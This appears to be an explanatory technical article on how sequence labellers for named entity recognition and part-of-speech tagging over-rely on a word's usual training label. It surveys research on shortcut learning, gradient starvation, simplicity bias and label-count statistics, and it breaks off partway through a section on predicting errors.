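# Token-label frequency as a shortcut in sequence labelling, and why it fails under distribution shift

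## Sequence labelling, label counts and shortcuts

Sequence labelling is the task of giving every word in a text a label. Examples include marking the disease names in medical abstracts and sorting words into nouns, verbs and adjectives. Programs learn to do this from text that people have labelled by hand, in which a given word tends to carry the same label each time it appears. Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, describe an error that this regularity led to. In the disease corpus on which they trained their model, "encephalopathy" was always the first word of a disease name. When the model was given a sentence beginning "Acute encephalopathy and cerebral vasospasm", in which the name starts one word earlier, it labelled "encephalopathy" as the start of the name and missed "acute".

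The association it had learned was sensible. "Encephalopathy" is a disease word, and a person who saw only that word would be right to guess a disease name. A labeller that discarded what it had learned about individual words would do far worse than one that kept it. To see when recalling a word's usual label stops being useful and becomes a fault, we need some knowledge of how the labels work, how models produce them and how researchers score the result.

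### One sentence, labelled twice

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define sequence labelling as mapping a sequence of inputs to a sequence of labels of the same length. Each input unit is a token, which may be a whole word or part of one. For example, Kim and Kang's software splits "COVID-19" into "COVID", a hyphen and "19". The table below labels one of the textbook's example sentences for two tasks. Part-of-speech tagging assigns each token its grammatical class. Named entity recognition (NER) finds the names and gives each a type, here person, organisation or location.

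| Token | Part of speech | Name label |
|---|---|---|
| Jane | proper noun | B-person |
| Villanueva | proper noun | I-person |
| of | preposition | O |
| United | proper noun | B-organisation |
| Airlines | proper noun | I-organisation |
| Holding | proper noun | I-organisation |
| discussed | verb, past tense | O |
| the | determiner | O |
| Chicago | proper noun | B-location |
| route | noun | O |
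| . | punctuation | O |

The letters in the last column reduce finding multi-word names to labelling each word. B (begin) marks the first token of a name, I (inside) marks any later token of the same name, and O (outside) marks everything else. Each type of name has its own B and I, but all types share one O, so a task with *n* types has 2*n* + 1 labels, or three if the corpus marks only diseases. A word's correct label depends on where the name starts as well as on what the word means. For example, "encephalopathy" is B on its own but I in "acute encephalopathy".

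### How a model produces labels

Most models in research on this shortcut start from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. BERT is the best-known example, and Kim and Kang's model, BioBERT, is BERT with further training on biomedical articles. The encoder reads the whole sentence and outputs a vector of numbers for each token. *Speech and Language Processing* explains in its chapter on *Masked Language Models* that this vector represents the token in its context, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank account".

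To make a labeller, developers add a small classifier on top. If *h*ᵢ is the vector for token *i* and *W* is a matrix of weights with one column per label, the model computes

*p*ᵢ = softmax(*h*ᵢ*W*).

The product *h*ᵢ*W* gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. The model predicts the most probable label for each token. Fine-tuning trains the model on hand-labelled sentences. At each token, the training procedure computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It then adjusts *W*, and usually the encoder too, to lower the total loss. The vector *h*ᵢ carries information about both the token and its neighbours, and no term in the loss sets how much the prediction should depend on each.

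### How researchers score the labels

Researchers usually score part-of-speech tagging by accuracy, the share of tokens with the right label. For names, they count whole names, and a predicted name is correct only if its first token, last token and type all match the human annotation. Precision (*P*) is the number of correct names divided by the number the model predicted, and recall (*R*) is the number of correct names divided by the number in the annotation. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

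Suppose a model labels the sentence in the table perfectly except that it labels "Villanueva" as O. Ten of eleven tokens are right, an accuracy of 91%. But the model has predicted "Jane" where the annotation has "Jane Villanueva", which counts as one false name and one missed name. Two of the three names it predicted are correct, and the annotation also has three names, so precision, recall and F1 are all 67%. The gap arises because the model is trained on words but evaluated on whole names, a mismatch that Jurafsky and Martin point out.

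### Label counts and the majority-label tagger

The regularity in the encephalopathy case has a simple measure. For a token *w* and a label *y*, count how often *w* carries *y* in the training data and divide by the number of times *w* occurs at all:

*p*(*y* | *w*) = count(*w*, *y*) / count(*w*).

A word that occurs fifteen times, eleven of them inside a name, has a share of 11/15, or 73%, for the label I. The full set of shares for one token is its token-label distribution, and the label with the largest share is its majority label. Kim and Kang report the shares for three words that figure in their model's errors:

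| Word | Training labels | Majority label | Test phrase | Correct label there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| encephalopathy | B 100% | B | acute encephalopathy | I |
| epithelial | O 100% | O | epithelial defects | B |
| defects | I about 73%, the rest B or O | I | epithelial defects | I |

"Defects" is usually labelled I because it appears in names such as "birth defects" and "atrial septal defects". I was also its correct label in the test phrase, but the model still found no disease there. The first word is usually labelled O, and O followed by I is not a valid name because a name must start with B. One word whose usual label is wrong can therefore make the model miss a name, even when the other word's usual label is right.

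These counts are enough to build a labeller that gives each word its most frequent label in the training data, whatever the sentence. This works surprisingly well for English part-of-speech tagging. According to the textbook chapter *Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2011), Charniak and colleagues showed in 1993 that it gets 90% of tags right, and it has served as a baseline ever since. Jurafsky and Martin report about 92% on *Wall Street Journal* text, compared with about 97% for the best taggers. Accuracy depends heavily on how the labeller handles words that never occurred in training, since it has no counts for them. Lecture slides from the University of Washington report 90.3% with a poor method of guessing the tags of unknown words and 93.7% with a good one.

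The tagger can reach 92% because one tag usually dominates, even for ambiguous words. For example, "a" may be the name of a letter, but it is nearly always a determiner. In the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, 86% of distinct words have only one tag, but the ambiguous ones are so common that they make up 55% of running text. "Back" can take six tags. Even if the tagger gets every unambiguous token right, it must also get about 85% of the ambiguous ones right to reach 92% overall.

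The five-point gap in per-token accuracy between a lookup table and the best taggers can understate how much context matters. Manning points out in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011) that per-token accuracy includes easy points for punctuation and for words with a single tag, and that the good taggers of the time labelled 97.3% of tokens correctly but got only about 56% of sentences entirely right. Sentences in the standard test portion average about 24 tokens, so a tagger with 92% accuracy would get roughly one sentence in seven entirely right if its errors were independent.

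Manning also found a form of the encephalopathy error in a tagger that predated today's encoders. "Slash" occurred several times in the training data, always as a verb, and the tagger failed on "a 60% slash in the common stock dividend", where it is a noun. Errors of this kind made up only 4.5 of the 100 he inspected. However, his test text came from the same newspaper and period as the training text, and he noted that accuracy drops markedly when topic, period or style changes.

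### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes appear in other positions, because it learned location and ignored shape.

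Both rules, shape and location, fit the training pictures perfectly and pass a test on new pictures drawn in the same way. Only a test on systematically different data can distinguish them. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) expresses this condition, called distribution shift, as *P*train(*X*, *Y*) ≠ *P*test(*X*, *Y*), meaning that inputs and labels occur together in different proportions in training and in use. For a majority-label rule, the relevant change is in *p*(*y* | *w*), which can change even when the text comes from the same source. The encephalopathy sentence, for example, came from the held-out part of the same corpus. Held-out text resembles the training text on average, but the label proportions for any one uncommon word may still differ between the two.

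Shortcut learning is older than neural networks. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions, was reading the faces of the people who asked them, and could not answer when he could not see a face. Statisticians and computer scientists studied related problems as covariate shift and dataset bias, and Geirhos and colleagues set out to bring these lines of work under one heading. A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), formally defines a correlation between an input feature and the label as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on a spurious correlation. In the survey's running example, a classifier meant to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance uses the water or land in the background instead. The background would be the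 relevant feature if the task were to classify habitats, and relying on the bird would then be a shortcut.

Token-label frequency does not fit this definition neatly. The background is not part of a bird, but the word "encephalopathy" is surely relevant to whether a disease name is present. A closer parallel, also discussed by Geirhos and colleagues, is a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Texture is useful for identifying animals, but the networks rely on it and disregard shape. A labeller makes the same mistake when it gives a word the label it usually had in training, despite good evidence in the sentence for another label.

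### A shortcut in sentence pairs

The best-known textual shortcut comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. To build large datasets for this task, researchers paid online workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' writing habits made some words predictive of the label. Workers often used negation to write contradictions, so "no", "never" and "nobody" became signs of that label. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Entailed hypotheses tended to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appeared in the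 example in the workers' instructions.

To measure the effect, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. A hypothesis cannot be entailed or contradicted without a premise, yet the classifier labelled 67.0% of examples correctly on SNLI, one of the two main datasets, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. They then split the test set into an easy part, which this classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The strongest full model they tried scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The model therefore relied on the artifacts to some degree, but 72.7% is far more than they can account for, because the hard part contains only examples where the artifacts are misleading or missing.

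Newer datasets have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis also succeed on data that language models wrote in place of human workers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction in SNLI.

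### What changes when every token has a label

A pair of sentences in an inference dataset has one label and counts as one training example. The word "never" can reveal that label only in hypotheses that contain it, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the most informative words are not very frequent. In sequence labelling, a thirty-word sentence supplies thirty training examples, and the model can use the token's identity as a shortcut in every one. The shortcut is also stronger than in inference. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 67% accuracy on SNLI, while a part-of-speech tagger that sees only the word it is tagging reaches about 92%.

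Labels in NER are also unbalanced, since most words in a text are not part of a name. In a thirty-word sentence with one two-word disease name, a model that labels every token O gets 28 of 30 tokens right, or 93%, and finds no diseases. Most of the terms in the training loss also come from O tokens, and for a word like "epithelial" in Kim and Kang's corpus, all of them do. Scoring by whole names partly corrects for this, because a model that drops "acute" from a name is marked as missing one name and predicting a false one. But this helps only to the extent that the test text contains names with words whose labels differ from their most frequent labels in training.

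## Why training favours the usual label, and when that fails

A word's usual label and the sentence around it are both evidence about the correct label. Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine them. Let *w* be the token, *c* its context and *y* a label. Then

*p*(*y* | *w*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *w*) × *p*(*c* | *y*, *w*).

The factor *p*(*y* | *w*) is the token-label distribution, and *p*(*c* | *y*, *w*) is how often the context *c* occurs among the uses of *w* with label *y*. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". We multiply the two factors for each label, then divide each product by the total so that the results sum to one.

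Suppose that "Jordan" occurs in a training corpus 900 times as a person and 100 times as a place, and that the phrase "a letter from Jordan" accounts for 5% of the person uses and 20% of the place uses. This context therefore favours "place" by 4 to 1. The table applies these made-up numbers to the training data and to new data in which the two uses are equally common.

| Occurrences of "Jordan" | Person | Place | Odds |
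|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, all contexts | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 for person |
| Training data, "a letter from Jordan" | 45 | 20 | 9 to 4 for person |
| New data, all contexts | 500 | 500 | even |
| New data, "a letter from Jordan" | 25 | 100 | 4 to 1 for place |

In the training data, "person" is the right label for this phrase 69% of the time, even though the context points to a place. In the new data, it is right 20% of the time. The phrase is as informative as before, and only the mix of uses has changed.

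Taking logarithms turns this calculation into a sum. In the training data, the log-odds for "person" are 2.20 from the word and −1.39 from the context, or 0.81 in total. In the new data, the word contributes 0, so the total is −1.39. The scores that go into a softmax differ by these log-odds, so a well-trained labeller in effect adds 2.20 to the score for "person" whenever the word is "Jordan". The training method called product of experts uses this additivity when it multiplies a model's probabilities by those of a predictor given only the label counts.

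Context can overturn the usual label only if it favours another label by more than the word's own odds. For a word with a 90% share, that means better than 9 to 1, and for a word with a 99% share, better than 99 to 1. The training counts for "encephalopathy" give the label I a share of zero, so multiplying by that share gives zero whatever the context. But that zero is only an estimate from a finite sample. Training examples of other disease words after "acute" are good reason to allow I for this one too.

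### Outdated shares and neglected context

A model that gives "Jordan" a 69% probability of being labelled "person" in "a letter from Jordan" has learned the training data perfectly. It makes errors on the new data because the label shares it learned are outdated, and training it on more text from the old source wouldn't help because that text has the same shares.

Ignoring context is a different fault. Suppose a model gives "Jordan" a 90% probability of being a person in every sentence, and "the border with Jordan" is a hundred times as common among place uses as among person uses. The correct odds in the training data are 100 to 9 for place, but the model still answers "person". It makes this mistake even on text from the source it was trained on.

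The model with outdated shares and the model that neglects context both label "Jordan" as "person" in "a letter from Jordan", so we can't tell from that error alone which fault caused it. We can tell by varying the context, because only the model with outdated shares switches to "place" when the context favours it strongly enough. If we know that the two uses are now equally common, subtracting 2.20 from the "person" score fully corrects the outdated shares, but it leaves the model that neglects context with even odds in every sentence.

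Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make almost the same distinction in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They observe that research on shortcuts has mostly covered cases where the best possible predictor for the training data would use the shortcut, as it would for "Jordan". They study tasks, such as judging hair colour from a photograph, where another feature fully determines the label but models still depend on a shortcut.

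Where the best predictor does use the association, removing it makes predictions worse on data like the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss, which implies that such reliance can improve results on such data. The proof concerns regression, but the same is true in the "Jordan" example, where a labeller that assumed even odds would answer "place" for "a letter from Jordan" and would be wrong 69% of the time on text from the old source.

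If a token never occurred in training, both counts in *p*(*y* | *w*) are zero and the fraction is undefined. The evidence must then come from the context, the word's spelling, and whatever the encoder learned about similar words in pretraining. If the software splits the word into familiar pieces, the pieces have label counts from other words, which may not suit the new word. A model that neglects context does worst on unseen tokens because it lacks both factors in the formula. If it falls back on the overall label shares, it will usually choose O and miss the name.

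### Why the training signal fades

The training loss is lowest for a model that uses both the word and its context, so it is not obvious why training should ever produce neglect. The explanation lies in the gradient, which determines how far each training step changes the weights. Let *z*ₖ be the model's score for label *k*, *p*ₖ the probability that softmax assigns to it, and *t*ₖ the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. For the cross-entropy loss *L*,

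∂*L*/∂*z*ₖ = *p*ₖ − *t*ₖ.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a label's score is the label's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct label. Every weight in the network changes in proportion to this gradient. With three labels and an untrained model, the correct label has a probability of about 1/3 and a gradient of −0.67. Once the model has learned to give that label a probability of 0.99 from the token alone, the gradient is −0.01. A context cue in the same sentence might have predicted the label equally well, but the weights for that cue now change at about one sixty-seventh of the original rate.

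This argument applies less well to words with mixed labels, such as "Jordan". A model that has learned only the 9-to-1 share gives "person" a probability of 0.9 at every use of the word. Each of the 900 person uses then has a gradient of −0.1 on the "person" score, and each of the 100 place uses has a gradient of +0.9. These sum to zero, so the weight that links "Jordan" to "person" stops changing. But the cue "a letter from" appears with 45 person uses and 20 place uses, so its gradients sum to 45 × (−0.1) + 20 × 0.9 = +13.5, and gradient descent lowers the "person" score when that cue is present. The model therefore keeps learning about context from words with mixed labels after it has stopped doing so from single-label words whose label it has learned. In part-of-speech tagging, ambiguous words are common enough for the model to learn a good deal this way. In a disease corpus, a single-label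 word like "epithelial" soon contributes almost nothing to what the model learns about context.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It analyses a simplified network trained on data where one feature occurs in every example of a class and another occurs in only some. Once the network detects the frequent feature, the rare one receives much less gradient, so the network learns it more slowly.

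*Gradient Starvation* (2020) extends the analysis and gives a simple demonstration in which a small network learns to separate two groups of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line can separate the groups, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the groups, so the horizontal coordinate alone is enough to separate them. The network then ignores the vertical coordinate and places its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard regularisers such as dropout did not change this.

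The paper also proves a version of the result for two features whose learning interacts. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their strengths in the data, with *s*₁ > *s*₂, and *z*₂* is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

d*z*₂* / d(*s*₁²) < 0.

Strengthening the dominant feature therefore makes the network learn less about the other. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights and allows only two labels, but the paper also reports experiments where the effect persists without these assumptions. According to the paper, starvation can help when the dominant feature is as reliable in the test data as in training, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that would only add noise.

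### When a model memorises the exceptions

Examples where a token has a less common label keep the gradient from vanishing, but a model can reduce its loss on them without learning the right cue. Puli and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear model and artificial data. One input equals the correct label in every example. Another, ten times as large, agrees with the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples but only 10% of the test examples. The other 298 inputs are random noise.

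The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% in the test, worse than guessing, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut gave the right answer and about 30% on the others. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and fitted the rest through their random noise, which is useless on new examples. Puli and colleagues trace this to gradient descent on cross-entropy, which approaches the solution that separates the training examples with the smallest possible weights. The shortcut input is large, so it needs only a small weight, and with hundreds of noise inputs the model can memorise the exceptions using small weights too.

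A sentence contains many details that a labeller could memorise in this way. If "Jordan" is a place in only a handful of training sentences, a labeller can get them right by associating "place" with any unusual word in them. Its training loss would be near zero, but it would have learned nothing general about places. Experiments are needed to show whether large pretrained encoders do this to the same degree, since their inputs are far from random noise and they start with some knowledge of how place names occur.

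### Simple patterns and frequent patterns

Gradient starvation explains why a network stops learning once it has a feature that works. Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to prefer simple rules, examines which feature a network learns first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) built datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predict the label. Scrambling the simple feature after training reduced the networks' performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference, in each of the three kinds of network tested.

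One of these datasets joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, so that a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck. The networks depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this task and disputes how far the result extends. It ranks the components of a trained network by importance, focuses on the highest-ranked ones, and finds that networks generally do respond to the photograph. Extreme simplicity bias may therefore describe a network's output better than it describes everything the network has learned.

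In both versions of that task, the digit is always right, so the photograph is redundant. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a case closer to "Jordan", where the simple feature is sometimes wrong. Each input is a list of values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither is informative alone. The third value is the shortcut, and it matches the label in a fraction 1 − *λ* of examples. They prove that a small network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and that the shortcut then suppresses the true rule. If *λ* shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and to zero on the rest, even with enough data for the network to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut.

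When *λ* is constant, they offer simulations and a simplified analysis of one neuron. Before the neuron learns the true rule, the shortcut's contribution to the score settles at log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*). For *λ* = 0.1 this is log 9 = 2.20, the same amount that "Jordan" contributes to "person". The neuron therefore first learns what a table of label counts would give, including the right degree of confidence. The true rule then grows at the rate 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) log((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), which is 0.40 for *λ* = 0.1 and 0.09 for *λ* = 0.01. By this estimate, a network would learn to use context more than four times as slowly for a 99-to-1 word as for a 9-to-1 word.

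The simulations of whole networks are less encouraging than the formula. In the run that LaBonte and Muthukumar show for *λ* = 0.1, the true rule stayed suppressed. With larger values of *λ*, it emerged after about 500 steps, but the shortcut remained in a separate group of neurons. However, their true rule is harder to learn than most context cues, because neither of its two values is useful by itself, whereas a word such as "Mr" before a name is already good evidence for a person.

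*Position* (2026), a position paper on training dynamics, reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones, and that language models develop early on a component that predicts each word from the previous word alone. It then raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, though in natural data frequent patterns also tend to be simple. The two explanations make the same prediction for a common word and its usual label, but different predictions for rare words. If frequency is what matters, a model should learn a common cue such as "Mr" before the usual label of a word that occurs twice.

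The amount of training data also matters. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the labels it fails to predict. As data accumulates, a learner should replace a simple shortcut with a more complex rule only when the rule saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description. Neural networks followed the predicted sequence on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark. If we know only the word, recording each label takes 0.47 bits for a word whose two labels occur in a 9-to-1 ratio, and 0.08 bits for a 99-to-1 word. A context rule that takes 100 bits to state and always gives the right label would shorten the total description after about 210 occurrences of the 9-to-1 word, or about 1,240 of the 99-to-1 word. It would never do so for a word with only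 one label. However, one rule can serve many words, and the savings add up across them.

Some evidence suggests that pretrained encoders learn in the same order, though it comes from tasks with one label per text. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on natural language inference and ranked words by how strongly and how often they occurred with one label. In 25% of examples, the word that most influenced the prediction was in the top 5% of this ranking. But that 5% consists largely of function words, punctuation and numbers, common in any sentence, so chance alone would produce many matches. They also report that the model picked up these words very early in training, but they froze the encoder for the first pass through the data, so their early snapshot shows what a new classifier could extract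 from BERT's existing vectors. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) makes a more direct comparison and finds that words with skewed labels contribute significantly more to predictions than randomly chosen words do.

### Which associations are spurious?

Researchers disagree about whether a link like the one between "Jordan" and "person" is legitimate at all. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 65 papers and found that very few used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Most defined spuriousness by whether the correlation was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a person would use, or caused harm. The "Jordan" link is clearly relevant, and people use it, but it does not hold up when the word's mix of uses changes.

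Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single feature in a language understanding task should give any information about the label. "Amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also occur in sarcastic or negated sentences. In their view, a model that relies on the word has learned reviewers' habits rather than language. They call a task a competency problem if *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) is uniform for every feature *x*ᵢ, such as the presence of a given word.

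They also model how real data comes to violate this condition. Suppose that a task has two equally common labels, and that whoever collects the examples rejects a fraction *r* of those in which a word occurs with label 0. Label 1 then has a share of 1/(2 − *r*) among the remaining examples with that word. Rejecting half of them raises the share from 1/2 to 2/3, and collecting more data in the same way does not lower it. To detect such a bias, they compute

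*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the observed share of one label among those occurrences, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. A large *z* means that chance is an unlikely explanation. Because *n* is in the formula, the test picks up slight imbalances in common words, which earlier methods missed. These imbalances affected models. When Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input, the 50 words with the highest *z* for a label raised its probability by 8 to 15 percentage points relative to the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

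Part-of-speech tagging is a hard case for the premise. Universal Dependencies, a project that publishes grammatically annotated text, has a page of counts for English determiners, *DET*, in which "the" is a determiner 10,714 times and something else 13 times. With 17 possible tags, *p*₀ is 1/17 and *z* is about 414. A value of about 5 would be significant even after Gardner and colleagues' correction for testing 28,000 words, so by their definition this is a very large artifact. But it is a fact of English grammar, and a corpus in which "the" was equally often a verb would not be English. Later counts in Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* omit "the" from the list of the most frequent ambiguous determiners, where it would rank first if it still had a second tag.

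The same page shows that the test does not identify the words that need context. "That" is a subordinating conjunction 1,166 times, a pronoun 1,112 times, a determiner 297 times and an adverb 18 times. Its majority label covers only 45% of its uses, so a lookup table gets most of them wrong, yet its *z* is about 85, far above the threshold. Gardner and colleagues partly concede this. When they apply their test to the parsing task of deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, they note that some strongly skewed pairs are not artifacts. For example, "of" almost never attaches to "have" because English hardly allows it.

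Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains why the test cannot separate these cases. The test measures informativeness, which is whether a word's presence changes the label probabilities. Invariance is whether the label would stay the same if we replaced the word. In his example, reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. If 90% of pizza reviews are positive, "pizza" is informative about sentiment, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentiment positive. Conversely, if writers used negation in exactly half of both positive and negative reviews, "delicious" would be uninformative by itself, but replacing it with "disappointing" would still reverse the sentiment. Neither property implies the other, and every word is uninformative only if the text is exactly balanced, which real text will almost never be.

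Eisenstein adds that frequencies tend to change from one kind of text to another, while basic facts about words stay stable. The token-label distribution mixes the two. It reflects facts about words, such as that "the" is a determiner and that "Jordan" can be a person or a place. It also reflects how often "Jordan" is a person, perhaps nine times in ten, which depends on who wrote the text and what it is about. Both appear in the counts in the same form, so they can be told apart only with knowledge of the subject, as Eisenstein argues of spurious correlations generally.

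Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, classify features more finely, using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if we replaced the feature with something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the first example's. They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, so a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient, so a model must use it together with the other words.

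A word's category under this scheme can change with the sentence. In "the border with Jordan", almost any name that fits is a place, so the label hardly depends on which name appears. In "a letter from Jordan", replacing the name with "Mary" or "Paris" can change the label, so the word is necessary. "Encephalopathy" is necessary in "acute encephalopathy", since "acute shortage" is not a disease, but it is not sufficient for the label B. "The" is nearly sufficient for the label "determiner" in any sentence, so it is barely spurious.

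Joshi and colleagues give two reasons why a model may rely too heavily on a necessary feature, which correspond roughly to the two faults described earlier. The training data may link the feature to one label more strongly than it should, or the model may have failed to learn how the feature combines with others. Deleting the feature fixes neither problem. A model's accuracy fell sharply when Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap, a necessary feature in natural language inference, from its internal vectors, but removing an irrelevant punctuation mark did little harm. Balancing the labels for each word also has limits, because the model must still learn the rarer combinations.

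Researchers can test whether a model ignores an irrelevant feature by replacing the feature and checking that the prediction stays the same. When the feature is necessary, they have to keep it and change the context, and the new context may itself be difficult. Joshi and colleagues compared two sets of sentence pairs in which the two sentences share most or all of their words but the first does not entail the second. RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, got 93.6% right when the pairs came from the same collection as its training data, but 56.2% on HANS, a set built to expose reliance on word overlap. The HANS pairs often require understanding constructions that are rare in the training data, such as the passive voice. A low score on a purpose-built test can therefore come from unfamiliar grammar as well as from the shortcut.

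## What label counts in the datasets show

Researchers can count labels before they train a model, so a count that predicts errors would let them identify in advance which words and names a labeller will get wrong. Three statistics summarise the token-label distribution, and one Arabic word illustrates all three. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025), a doctoral thesis on name recognition in Arabic and English, reports that the word for "European" occurs 22 times in the training portion of ANERCorp, a corpus of Arabic news articles. It appears inside an organisation's name 15 times (label I) and outside any name 7 times (label O).

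Label consistency is the share of a token's training occurrences that carry the same label as the test occurrence. *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition* (Fu, Liu and Neubig, 2020) defines it for tokens and for whole names. In the earlier notation, it is *p*(*y* | *w*), where *y* is the correct label in the test sentence.

Label entropy measures how mixed a token's training labels are, whatever its label in the test:

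*H*(*w*) = −Σ *p*(*y* | *w*) log₂ *p*(*y* | *w*), summed over all labels *y*.

It is zero for a word with only one label and one bit for a word split evenly between two. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a label's share for this token with its share among all tokens:

PMI(*w*, *y*) = log₂ [*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*)].

*CLEANANERCorp* (Al-Duwais, Al-Khalifa and Al-Salman, 2024) reports that 111,921 of the 125,102 words in the training portion (89.5%) have the label O and 2,691 (2.2%) are organisation words.

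| Correct label of "European" in the test | Label consistency | Label entropy | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| organisation | 68% | 0.90 bits | 5.0 bits |
| O | 32% | 0.90 bits | −1.5 bits |

The PMI of 5.0 bits means that "European" is about 32 times as likely as the average word to belong to an organisation's name.

The three statistics can mark different words as risky. In Kim and Kang's disease corpus, "encephalopathy" always had the label B in training, so its entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. Its consistency with the test label I is also zero, and the model got it wrong. When a word's role changes, it is most misleading if its training labels were uniform. Kim and Kang note that high label consistency can also harm generalisation, whereas earlier work had blamed low consistency. The two findings are compatible because Kim and Kang use "consistency" to mean agreement among the training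 labels, while Fu and colleagues use it to mean agreement between the training labels and the test label.

PMI is low even for words that are always labelled O. Because O covers 89.5% of ANERCorp's training words, such a word has a PMI of only 0.16 bits. PMI would therefore make a word like "epithelial" look harmless, although Kim and Kang's model missed a disease because that word had always been labelled O. Consistency, entropy and PMI also ignore how often a word occurs, unlike the *z* statistic of Gardner and colleagues. A word that appears once, in an organisation's name, has a consistency of 100% with that label, an entropy of zero and a PMI of 5.5 bits, which is higher than the PMI of "European", a word that occurs 22 times.

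Consistency also depends on whether B and I are treated as separate labels. Fu and colleagues merge them, so a token counts only as part of a person, a place and so on. Their measure would give "encephalopathy" a consistency of 100% in "acute encephalopathy" and hide the error about where the name starts. Younes keeps B and I apart. For example, the Arabic word for "son of" occurs 114 times in ANERCorp's training portion, 103 times as I and 8 times as B in a person's name, and 3 times with other labels. When it continues a name in the test portion, its consistency is 90%, and when it starts one, 7%. Merging B and I would make both figures 97%.

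### How well consistency predicts errors

Fu and colleagues tested eight attributes as predictors of where NER models fail. Four are label consistency and training frequency, each measured for names and for tokens. The other four are name length, sentence length, and the numbers of names and of unseen words, both relative to sentence length. They trained twelve models, from a classical tagger with hand-designed features to networks built on the pretrained encoders ELMo, Flair and BERT. The six datasets were CoNLL-2003, a standard English newswire benchmark; WNUT-2016, a set of tweets; and four parts of OntoNotes 5.0, covering broadcast news, broadcast conversation, magazines and weblogs.

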